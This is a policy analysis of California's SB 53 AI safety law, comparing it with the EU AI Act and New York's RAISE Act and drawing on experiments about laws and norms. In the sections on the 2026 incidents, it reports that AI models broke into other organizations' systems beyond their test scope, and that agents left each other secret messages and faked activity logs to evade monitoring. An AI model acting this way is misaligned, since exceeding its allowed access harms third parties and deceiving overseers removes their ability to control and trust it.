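This is some of the best support for the view that people learn about approval from a law, rather than about danger. In a research team where seven of ten engineers want more testing for biological risks but each thinks only three do, news that the state has passed a law could make those seven more willing to speak up without changing anyone's opinion. But if the engineers discuss the subject every day and already know the number is seven, they would learn nothing new from the law. AI developers employ many people who argue about safety constantly, so the handshake result may be the better guide. Also, few of these people would have heard about SB 53 through anything as prominent as a prime minister's announcement to the whole nation.

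Lockdowns coincide with many other changes, so their effects are hard to isolate. Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2023), in *Law and Norms*, avoided this problem by studying legal thresholds. Where the limit for drivers is a blood alcohol level of 0.08%, someone at 0.081% is almost exactly as drunk as someone at 0.079%. If people consider the first driver's behavior much less acceptable, the law must explain the difference.

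They described situations like this to 7,000 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and China, and used payments to encourage honest answers about social norms. They concluded that laws can change norms. Their explanation is that people judge someone's character by whether they break the law, so lawbreaking damages a person's image even when it does no extra harm. An earlier version, Lane and Nosenzo's *Law and norms*, had around 800 participants and found an effect often but not always. Some evidence suggested that the effect was stronger when a breach was likely to be intentional and easy to measure.

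Parts of SB 53 meet those conditions. A developer that reports an incident on day 16 has clearly missed the 15-day deadline, and outsiders may think worse of it even if the extra day did no damage. But a developer with an uninspiring plan for reducing risk has not clearly broken a rule. The method is also limited because it compares behavior just above and just below a threshold, so it cannot show whether drunk-driving laws made people disapprove more of drunk driving in general. That broader effect is closer to what supporters hope SB 53 will have on attitudes toward catastrophic risk.

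### Does a small measure use up support for a large one?

Some of the strongest evidence for the critics' fear comes from six experiments on climate policy, published in 2019. Participants imagined they were policymakers and decided whether to introduce a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Some could also choose a "nudge", which would enroll households in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. These participants could choose both policies, but they were less likely to choose the tax than those who weren't offered the nudge.

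The table shows the main comparisons. In the last three, everyone considered both policies, and the researchers changed only which one came first.

| Participants | Support for the tax alone, or first | Support for the tax with the nudge available, or first |
|---|---|---|
| 201 online participants | 70% | 55% |
| 401 online participants, repeating the first test | 72% | 63% |
| 399 online participants who read more about the tax's costs | 46% | 38% |
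| 402 others who read about the costs | 45% | 26% |
| 409 online participants | 61% | 43% |
| 321 alumni of a public policy school | 76% | 59% |
| 379 online participants | 70% | 60% |

Three of these differences, of 8 to 10 points, are not statistically significant by the usual standard, but all the differences are in the same direction. Another group of 400 could choose a nudge about retirement savings. That option had no effect on support for the carbon tax (44% in both cases), so people were not just reluctant to choose two policies at once. Considering the tax first did not make people less willing to support the nudge. The researchers think a nudge gives people false hope that they can solve a problem cheaply.

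They also found two ways to remove the effect. When they told participants that the nudge would reduce emissions only slightly, support for the tax was 72%. When they instead explained that the government could use the revenue from the tax to lower other taxes, support was 73%. Support for the nudge did not fall significantly in either case.

For supporters of SB 53, this suggests that a weak law may do less damage to the chances of stronger ones if the people who passed it keep admitting that it is weak. Newsom's remark that the act does not do enough is such an admission, as is the finding that additional legislation may be needed. Calling the act "guardrails" probably has the opposite effect. Its definition of catastrophic risk might too, if people who hear that a law covers mass death assume that the law does much to prevent such deaths.

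The government provided the nudge in these experiments, whereas Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested measures that companies adopt voluntarily. In experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials, they found that fairly modest voluntary programs made all three groups less likely to seek strict regulation. In a summary for Stanford GSB (2019), Malhotra explained that companies may do more than the law requires to convince these groups that costly regulation is unnecessary.

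The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. In the 2017 draft, Malhotra and colleagues reported an effect only when nearly all companies did. When safety policies are voluntary, someone can always point to a company that has none. California's SB 53 removed the most obvious examples by requiring every large developer to publish a framework. The law might therefore strengthen the reassuring effect of policies that companies had already begun to adopt.

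A later attempt to repeat the finding mostly failed. *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Kim, Macey and Underhill, 2023) reports two experiments with more than 2,800 participants chosen to resemble the American population. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to search the data afterward for a favorable result.

In the first experiment, reading about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste had no statistically significant effect on participants' support for laws that require refundable deposits on bottles. The pledges made the company seem more moral and credible, but did not help it persuade people to support or oppose the laws.

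Kim and colleagues designed their second experiment to make crowding out more likely to appear. They used insecticides that harm bees, the subject on which Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest effect, because people were less likely to have fixed opinions about it. They described Walmart's efforts, added an endorsement from an environmental group, and gave all participants arguments against regulation. Even so, support for regulation rose by about 3 points out of 100.

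They also repeated the earlier test in which a whole industry acts, and found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had absorbed the information, support for regulation fell by less than 2 points, a borderline statistically significant result.

Kim and colleagues found evidence of two reactions that partly cancel out. People who read about Walmart's efforts thought the problem was already being solved, which was associated with less support for regulation. They also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose new rules, which was associated with more support. Something similar could happen with SB 53. A voter might conclude that California has dealt with AI risk, or that regulation is clearly possible because the companies are already operating under it.

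The choice participants faced probably explains much of the difference between a fall of 15 points and one of 2. In the carbon tax experiments, participants saw the cheap policy alongside the expensive one. Kim and colleagues' participants mostly read about something a company was doing and then gave their opinion of a law. Most voters who hear of SB 53 will be in a similar position to Kim and colleagues' participants. A legislator choosing between a disclosure bill and an audit bill in the same week is much closer to the participants in the carbon tax experiments.

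### From students to companies and legislators

Students in these games gave up a dollar or two, while disclosing a danger may cost a company tens of millions. A slight wish to do what others expect can easily outweigh a dollar, but it is much less likely to outweigh a delayed launch, especially when a board must approve the decision and no single director feels responsible for it.

The number of companies also matters. In the invented disclosure game from the case for SB 53, a developer published if it thought its one rival was at least two-thirds likely to do the same. If it had four rivals instead, and would suffer if even one stayed silent, it would need to be at least two-thirds sure that all four would publish. If each is 80% likely to publish, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is only 41%. For the developer to publish, the law would have to persuade it that each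 rival was about 90% likely to do so. Five companies are still few enough to watch each other closely, which might make that confidence possible, but they would then be learning more from each other's conduct than from the statute.

Large companies sometimes respond to requests that carry no penalty. More than 1,200 of them joined the US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 program, pledging to cut emissions of 17 toxic pollutants by more than the law required. Innes and Sam (2008) found that the program reduced pollution, and that companies were more likely to join if they operated in states with larger environmentalist constituencies. This suggests that they cared about outside pressure, as an AI developer might too. But it also suggests that the request itself may have mattered less than the people who were ready to complain if a company refused.

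The evidence on beliefs applies more easily to companies, because they are made up of individuals. An engineer who learns from a law that others share her concerns is in much the same position as a Briton who learned that their neighbors supported a lockdown. Whether her employer then behaves differently depends on how much power she has.

Kim and colleagues tested only the general public, but Malhotra and colleagues found an effect among government officials, which strengthens the evidence of displacement among legislators. In the carbon tax experiments, a little over half of the policy school alumni had held jobs that influenced public policy, and the effect also appeared in a separate analysis of this group. Despite their expertise, the alumni on average rated the nudge as slightly more effective than the tax.

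Unlike these participants, real legislators hear from lobbyists. An advocacy group that tells a committee how little SB 53 requires gives it the same kind of information that removed the effect in the laboratory, while a company that tells the committee to wait and see does the opposite. The experiments also measured opinions within minutes, whereas displacement in a legislature would happen over years.

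Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on AI tested headlines, not laws. A direct test of displacement would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could ask three groups of people whether they support mandatory audits of frontier models. The first group would be told nothing beforehand, the second would read a description of SB 53, and the third would read the same description along with a plain statement that companies set their own danger thresholds. If support was lower in the second group than in the first, but higher again in the third, critics would have good evidence for their fear of displacement, and the law's supporters would know how to reduce the risk.

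This test would be cheap to run on the public but difficult to run on legislators. Researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group to reliably detect a fall of 5 percentage points. Even two groups would require about 3,200 people, and the United States has only about 7,400 state legislators.

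## What California's disclosure and reporting rules have produced

Supporters of SB 53 expected it to give companies and employees a place to report safety problems. In 2026, the act's first year in force, four large developers acknowledged that their models had broken into other organizations' systems. As far as anyone outside the government can tell, none of this news came through the act's reporting channel.

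### Three streams of information

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires companies to publish some information, send some to the state in confidence, and report certain incidents.

The rules have produced two kinds of public document, frameworks and transparency reports. A basic transparency report has to give only the company's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, give their results and state how far outside evaluators took part. It can put all this in a system card, the technical document that developers were already publishing with new models.

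Companies may black out trade secrets and details that bear on cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years. But according to the San Francisco Public Press, a local newsroom, SB 53 gives no official the authority to review the redactions. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General see unredacted plans.

The confidential reports cover models that companies use internally, perhaps long before release. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this use. Only officials with a specific need to know may read the summary.

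Incident reports are the third stream. Most go to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but a developer can send an urgent 24-hour notice to another appropriate authority, such as the local police. The standard report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether the incident involved internal use, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the state laws do not specify what investigation must follow a report or what evidence a company must keep.

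California has set up a portal for reporting incidents, linked from Cal OES's page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Developers and members of the public can both submit reports, but the office is required to review only the developers' reports. The office also seems to be gaining some expertise, since Michael Chen, who helped write the implementation guide by Ziosi and colleagues, now works there.

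### From promise to obligation

Most of the public documents were of a kind developers had already been publishing voluntarily, though according to SB 53's findings, some had reported less consistently than others. The risk of a lawsuit for violating a framework was new.

California's rules apply to very few companies. The San Francisco Public Press counted five (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI), while Brookings estimated between five and eight and included Microsoft. Brookings also wrote that no existing model had reached the act's computing threshold, which would mean that no company yet had obligations under it. That seems doubtful, and OpenAI has said that it complies with the act rather than claiming to be exempt.

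The first public dispute about compliance came within six weeks. In early February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then alleged that a "high" rating required safeguards against the model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had released the model without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

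OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. Based on its tests and the judgment of its internal experts, the company had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex did not. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the company had no definitive way to measure such autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found no ambiguity. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have fixed any unclear wording before the release.

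The legal question is whether the framework required the safeguards, which is narrower than the argument about safety. If the framework did require them, OpenAI broke its duty to comply with it, and good faith might not be much of a defense, because the act's good-faith exception covers only misleading statements. If it did not, OpenAI broke no promise, even if releasing the model without the safeguards was reckless. A court would therefore have to interpret a rule that OpenAI wrote, with the help of a clarification that OpenAI published in the model's system card. This is an early and fairly pure example of a company writing the rules that it is legally required to follow.

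Supporters of SB 53 can still take some comfort from the episode. The Midas Project, an outside group, compared two public documents, noticed a possible gap, and could describe it as a violation of state law instead of a broken promise. The OpenAI system card also contains much more than the act's basic list, including advice on limiting which websites the coding agent can visit. But OpenAI was publishing system cards before the act, so the group could probably have found the same gap in 2025, though with less reason to expect anyone to do something about it.

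It is not clear whether anyone has investigated. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and no result seems to be public. A week later, Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta was setting up a program to hold AI companies accountable. The investigation he discussed concerned xAI's chatbot producing sexualized images of people without their consent, not catastrophic risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted that enforcement would depend on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, and so far that looks right.

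Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the act requires so little. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if they approached certain dangers, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported the finding in July 2026.

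Companies may have dropped promises partly because SB 53 made breaking them riskier. Competition also gave companies a reason to drop them, and the finding does not separate the two effects.

### A hack below the threshold

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing some of its models when they broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had to report the incident only if it met at least one of the four parts of the act's definition of a critical safety incident.

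| Part of the definition | Harm required | The Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or stealing them | Death or bodily injury | No known injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | More than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in property damage, on the usual reading | Nothing close to this |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | Arguably a loss of control, but no known injury |
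| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | None | Open to argument |

The incident resembled the act's idea of a catastrophe in everything except the harm it did, but the first three parts of the definition require harm. A developer would have to file a report if a model escaped its control and caused one technician to break a wrist, but not if the model spent a month inside ten companies' networks without injuring anyone, unless the fourth part applied.

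The fourth part, which covers deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring, is harder to dismiss. Mission Local, the San Francisco news site that published Pho's article, describes an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking a log is at least a plausible example of such deception.

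The act excludes deception only in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". That is narrower than KQED's report that the act "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking ability, which is not obviously a test of whether a model will falsify records. KQED also reported that the models had instructions to hack, but that nobody had told them to break into another company.

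Whether the deception showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", the remaining condition, is a close question. One could argue that a model able to escape a test and hide what it did meets the condition, or that it doesn't because the damage was modest and the methods ordinary. The California Assembly's background paper for legislators, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), quotes a Politico article on Hugging Face's analysis, which found that most skilled hackers could use the techniques, although the models worked much faster than people could.

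At an Assembly hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the act was not meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is true, but few cybersecurity incidents involve an AI company's own models attacking someone else.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, raised a broader doubt at the hearing, saying it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The legislators' background paper, written by staff of the committees that oversee the act, listed reportable incidents as those that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. It left out deception, the only part of the reporting duty that requires no harm. Companies' lawyers may be tempted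 to overlook that part too.

Other rules would probably have covered the hack. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) concludes that it was reportable under that Act but warns that future incidents may not be. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have applied. Governor Newsom's office answered that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". The proposed ASSURE Act would try to close the gap.

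A lower reporting threshold might have mattered most before July. The intrusion into Hugging Face lasted from July 9 to July 13, and OpenAI publicly identified its models as the cause on July 21. If a 15-day deadline had started when the intrusion ended, OpenAI would not have had to report to the state until July 28, a week after that public statement. But OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. Under a law that required reports of near misses, officials could have received a warning by mid-June, weeks before the models reached Hugging Face. It is unclear whether the earlier activity was serious enough for any sensible reporting rule to cover, because OpenAI's outside investigators did not examine it.

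### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On August 21, OpenAI called for California to strengthen SB 53, saying the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had lobbied against the bill a year earlier.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI wanted the act to require companies to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

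The company had reasons other than public safety for its proposal. It said that improving its own security had taken "substantial engineering work" and caused costly delays to its research. A company that has already taken such precautions usually wants its rivals to take them too. Darren Kimura, a chief executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, pointed out that smaller competitors might struggle to afford them. This does not make the proposal a bad one, since the theory of focal points expects a law to help exactly those companies that would gladly take a precaution if everyone did.

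OpenAI's request to amend SB 53 complicates both sides' arguments about the act. The existing statute made it easy for OpenAI to say what it wanted, as the act's supporters had hoped. But the company changed its position after a hack that the act did not cover, so nothing in the state's incident files can have caused the change. Mandatory monitoring would also add little to public knowledge unless the Legislature widened the reporting duty, because a company could find something alarming in its models and not disclose it.

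### What employees can report

When a company has no duty to report, its employees may be the only people who can tell the state what happened. The San Francisco Public Press found that early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, corporate officer or board member. Amendments between September 2 and September 5, 2025 narrowed this to the few safety employees covered by the final act. Contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, so the change excluded many people.

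Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which sponsored the bill, defended limiting whistleblower protection. He said companies feared that broad protection would expose trade secrets and that some employees would abuse it. The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, called the narrower scope "concerning". When the newspaper asked who had requested the change, Wiener's office said it could not answer.

The newspaper's criticism of who qualifies for protection is sound, but its account of what those employees can report seems wrong. It presents the act as protecting them only after someone has been hurt, except when they correctly predict a catastrophe. The act protects a covered employee with "reasonable cause to believe" that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, so she does not have to wait for an injury or be right.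 She can also report any violation of the act. Wiener told the newspaper that he thought the protection applied before or after harm, which fits the statute better.

Suppose an employee on a developer's safety team learned that the company's models had been behaving strangely during tests. She could take her concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority, her manager or a colleague with power to investigate, if she could reasonably connect them to a catastrophic risk as the act defines it. A large developer must also give her an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates on any investigation. The act's list of people she can safely tell does not include journalists or the Office of Emergency Services, which runs the incident portal.

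The second employee maintains the company's servers and is not a covered employee. An older section of the Labor Code still protects him if he reports a violation of law. But the strange behavior may not meet the narrow definition of a critical safety incident. In that case the company breaks no law by keeping quiet about it, and he, like most of its staff, has no violation to report.

People inside AI companies who spoke up in 2026 seem to have done so mostly in public. Mission Local reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading companies signed a letter calling for slower development, and that an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over safety in September. Only the Attorney General's office would know whether anyone also used the protected reporting route.

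### Reports that nobody else can read

California's Public Records Act does not apply to incident reports, assessments of internal use, or reports from covered employees. The Legislature said that publishing them could threaten public safety or interfere with the response to an incident. That is reasonable for a report describing a security hole that the company has not yet fixed. But the exemption has no expiry date, so the report stays exempt after the company fixes the hole.

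The public would not have learned anything about Hugging Face from a stricter definition alone. OpenAI could have filed its four items and said nothing else. The Office of Emergency Services or the Attorney General could have passed the report to the Legislature, the governor, federal officials or other agencies, but neither would have been required to. KQED contrasts this with California's data breach rules, which require hacked companies to disclose the breaches.

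The main exception to this secrecy is a set of annual summaries. Starting January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the Legislature and governor anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports. The Department of Technology's first recommendations on the act's definitions are due by the same date.

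None of these reports seems to have appeared early. In August 2026, the Office of Emergency Services' page on the act showed no annual report or count of filings. The California Department of Technology stopped accepting public comments on the definitions on June 1, and its page had no recommendations at that stage.

The first count of incidents may be hard to interpret, because a very high reporting threshold makes it difficult to tell whether a count of zero means that no reportable incidents occurred or that companies failed to report them. Suppose each of five companies had a 10% chance of an event that met the definition. The chance that none of them had one is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so a zero would be unsurprising and would provide very little evidence about whether companies were obeying the law. If the definition were wide enough that each company had a 60% chance of a reportable event, five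 honest companies would have only a 1% chance of reporting nothing, and a zero would be a good reason to investigate.

If the total were one or two, readers could probably guess which company had filed, because there are so few companies. Officials may then feel obliged to remove the details that would make the report useful.

### How the news came out

OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face started a series of disclosures. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News, covers most of them, and Mission Local adds the incident in Germany.

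| Incident | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, and OpenAI named its models as the cause on July 21 |
| Anthropic's models got into three organizations' systems | Anthropic searched its old test logs and announced what it found |
| A Meta model hacked another company | Meta announced it after Anthropic had disclosed a related testing problem |
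| Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May | Google confirmed it after an inquiry from *The Wall Street Journal* |
| An OpenAI agent got into an Australian health statistics portal in June | Australia's prime minister announced it after a call with Sam Altman |
| OpenAI agents hijacked a German website in May | Reuters reported it |

Anthropic's case is probably the best support here for the view that companies will disclose more when others do. At the August hearing, recorded in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Kyla Guru of Anthropic testified that the company had reviewed 141,000 test logs because of the incident at OpenAI. It found three cases, stopped the testing, told the organizations affected and brought in an outside group. This is how disclosure is supposed to work in the case for SB 53, with one company's openness making it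 less risky for the next company to be open. Guru did not credit the statute for the review.

Voluntary disclosure also let the companies decide how much to disclose and when. On July 24, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. According to MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026), the company published the 38-page report on August 26 and worked with the security firm CrowdStrike and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research.

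That is far more than SB 53's four-item form would have produced. But OpenAI limited METR and Redwood to examining events between June 26 and July 13, and the two groups agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. Casar, a member of Congress, asked for the logs, but OpenAI did not release them, and he called its answer "insufficient".

Officials who wanted to require more of OpenAI relied on other laws. Fifteen state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, directed the company to preserve its records of the hack. Their letter, summarized by MLex (2026), cited consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. Bonta opened his own investigation. He already had a binding agreement with OpenAI from its 2025 restructuring that included security commitments, according to a Politico report relayed in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta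 investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

SB 53 may have had some effect on what the companies chose to publish, because its ban on misleading statements covers voluntary reports about catastrophic risk as well as required ones. A developer could be penalized for publishing a dishonest account of an escape, but not for publishing no account. This makes published accounts slightly more trustworthy, but it also gives developers slightly more reason to publish nothing.

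Companies could choose not to disclose incidents. When KQED covered the Hugging Face hack in July, it warned that companies that had disclosed nothing might still have had similar incidents. Google had disclosed nothing, although its model had hacked three companies in May.

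## How the wording shapes later rules and standards

California's reporting rule did not cover the Hugging Face hack, largely because of a few words about death and bodily injury. How long such a gap lasts depends on who has the power to interpret or replace those words.

Supporters of SB 53 expect later rulemakers to start from its definitions. Those definitions could leave officials room to judge, if the wording is open, or bind them in advance, if it sets a number. If a law lets a city limit "excessive" noise, the city's engineers can work out what is excessive and change their minds later. If the law sets the limit at 85 decibels and doctors then find that 75 damages hearing, the engineers have to enforce 85 until the legislature amends the law.

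### The European Union's broad term

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the best test so far, because experts and officials have already turned its wording into detailed procedures. Article 3(65), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale from a model to the products other companies build on it.

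The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk sets no minimum death toll and lists no weapons. A model that gave bad medical advice through a thousand different apps would fall outside SB 53 but might fall under this definition, though a lawyer could object that bad advice is not specific to the most capable models. High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed" what the most advanced models can do, according to the Act's text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*. The threshold therefore rises as the most advanced models improve, so a model that qualifies in 2026 may not qualify in 2029, even if it is just as dangerous.

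Articles 51 to 55 attach duties to the term.

| Article | Content |
|---|---|
| 51 | A model poses systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or if the European Commission designates it. The Act presumes high-impact capabilities above 10^25 computing operations |
| 52 | The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the capability test, and may argue that its model poses no systemic risk |
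| 53 | Makers of all general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and summarize their training data |
| 54 | Companies outside the EU must appoint a representative there |
| 55 | Makers of models with systemic risk must test them, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity |

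SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its approach to mitigation, but Article 55 requires it to mitigate, so companies needed to know what "systemic risk" included. The EU answered mainly through a voluntary Code of Practice, which DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* dates to July 10, 2025. Independent experts drafted it, with comments from companies and civil society groups. A company can use the code to show that it complies with the Act if it follows it, but one that declines, as Meta did, has to show this in some other way.

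The code's safety chapter names four risks that every signatory with a covered model must examine:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

Signatories must also look for other risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, the same categories as in the definition. For each risk, a company decides in advance what level it will accept, tests the model, estimates the risk and goes ahead only if the result is acceptable. It then sends a report to the Commission's AI Office. The code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, even if nobody was hurt.

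The EU's definition probably isn't the source of this list. California also listed weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control two months later, in a definition with completely different wording. Both lists probably owe more to the safety policies that leading companies had been publishing since 2023. The EU's definition gave the drafters authority to ask for action on these dangers. It may also explain why manipulation is on the list, because manipulation fits much more easily under harm to "society as a whole" than under California's threshold of 50 deaths.

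Recital 110 of the Act probably had more influence on the list. Like a finding in an American law, it imposes no duty. It mentions weapons, hacking and models that copy themselves, as well as harmful bias, which the code's drafters left off the mandatory list. The drafters therefore chose among the risks in the recital, and critics who worry about present harms have some reason to dislike their choice.

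Broad wording makes the law less certain. Christoph Winter, director of the Institute for Law & AI, says in its announcement (LawAI, 2026) that many of the Act's most important provisions on these models "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation". Winter also advised the AI Office on the code, so he is not speaking as an opponent of the Act.

The duties began to apply on August 2, 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to fine companies for breaking them on August 2, 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing other parts of the Act, chiefly its rules for high-risk systems such as hiring software, but did not propose changing the August 2026 date for these fines. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For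 a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

### New York's rule-writing office

New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, combines California's definition of catastrophic risk with an office that can write rules. The drafters followed California closely. Even the findings in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) include praise for AI's help with "wildfire forecasting and prevention", a more pressing concern in California than in New York. GRC Report's *New York Moves to Rein In Frontier AI* quotes Governor Kathy Hochul as saying the law creates "a unified benchmark".

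The office, called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), is part of the Department of Financial Services. Section 1429 of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* authorizes the office to adopt rules "as needed" and to consider additional reporting or publication requirements. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, contrasts this with California, whose agency has no such broad power. The firm also notes that the department has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade, so it may use its new authority energetically.

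How far that authority extends is debatable. Suppose DIGIT required companies to report every time a model escaped from a test environment, whether or not anyone was hurt. Most escapes would fall outside the act's definition of a critical safety incident, a definition also taken from California. DIGIT could argue that section 1429 lets it ask for more than the definition covers. A developer could reply that the legislature had already decided which incidents matter. New York courts sometimes accept arguments like the developer's. In 1987 the state's highest court struck down restrictions on indoor smoking because health officials had made policy choices that belonged to legislators.

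The findings could help decide that dispute, because Section 1429 ties any additional requirements to the act's "underlying purpose", which the findings describe mainly as transparency. Requiring companies to report near misses would fit that purpose well, but requiring them to pass a safety test before releasing a model would fit it poorly, even if the test made people much safer.

DIGIT could also do a good deal by interpreting the act's existing words. It could state, for example, that a test of hacking ability does not count as one designed to elicit deception, which would remove one of the doubts that the Hugging Face hack raised. The wording of the two states' framework requirements also differs slightly, although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the required frameworks identical. California asks how a developer "approaches" ten topics, while New York requires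 it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. New York's wording gives DIGIT some basis for rejecting a vague framework.

The office's first public steps were administrative. In September, Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that a former compliance chief at an AI security company would be the office's deputy director. DIGIT opened a registration portal for large developers on November 10, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026). Even registration involves some discretion, because the act lets the office decide what information the form must contain.

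StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that a bill introduced in late October would let DIGIT limit the computing power a company uses for training when necessary to reduce catastrophic risks. If the bill keeps the current definition of "catastrophic risk", which now determines what a company must write about, that definition would also determine when the state could impose such limits. Lawyers would then have much more reason to dispute whether a thousand small frauds count as "a single incident".

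### What California can and cannot adjust

California gave its agencies much less discretion. The Department of Technology reviews each year which models and developers the law covers, but it can only recommend changes, so the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million stay until the Legislature changes them.

Under the act, as reproduced in AGORA, the factors the department must consider include thresholds in federal law and international standards, how early a developer can tell whether the law covers it, and whether outsiders can check this. These criteria favor measuring computing power over what a model can do. A company knows how much computing it plans to use before training starts, but it cannot be sure how good a model will be at designing pathogens until it has built and tested the model.

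Computing power is an imprecise measure of a model's risk. LawAI describes thresholds based on computing or money as less sensitive to that risk than a trigger tied to what AI can do. The EU's drafters expected their computing threshold to become outdated, since the European Commission's *Recital 111* calls it "initial" and mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to adjust it.

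Those two trends cause opposite problems. If the cost of computing halved every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $3 million in ten years, and California's threshold would cover companies that nobody considers frontier developers. But if better algorithms let a company build an equally dangerous model with a twentieth of the computing, the law might not cover that model at all.

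The EU can deal with both problems more easily because its threshold creates only a presumption. The Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. A company whose model exceeds it can argue that the model's specific characteristics make it safe (EY, 2025), and the Commission decides whether the evidence is good enough.

| Wording | Who can change it | Scheduled review |
|---|---|---|
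| EU: 10^25 operations | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or Council objects | None on a fixed date, but the recital calls for adjustment over time |
| EU: definition of systemic risk | The European Parliament and Council, through new legislation | Only as part of general reviews of the Act |
| California: 10^26 operations and $500 million | The Legislature | Yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology |
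| California: more than 50 people or $1 billion, and the listed conduct | The Legislature | None |
| New York: all of its definitions | The legislature | Yearly reports from DIGIT, starting in 2028, which may recommend any change to the act |

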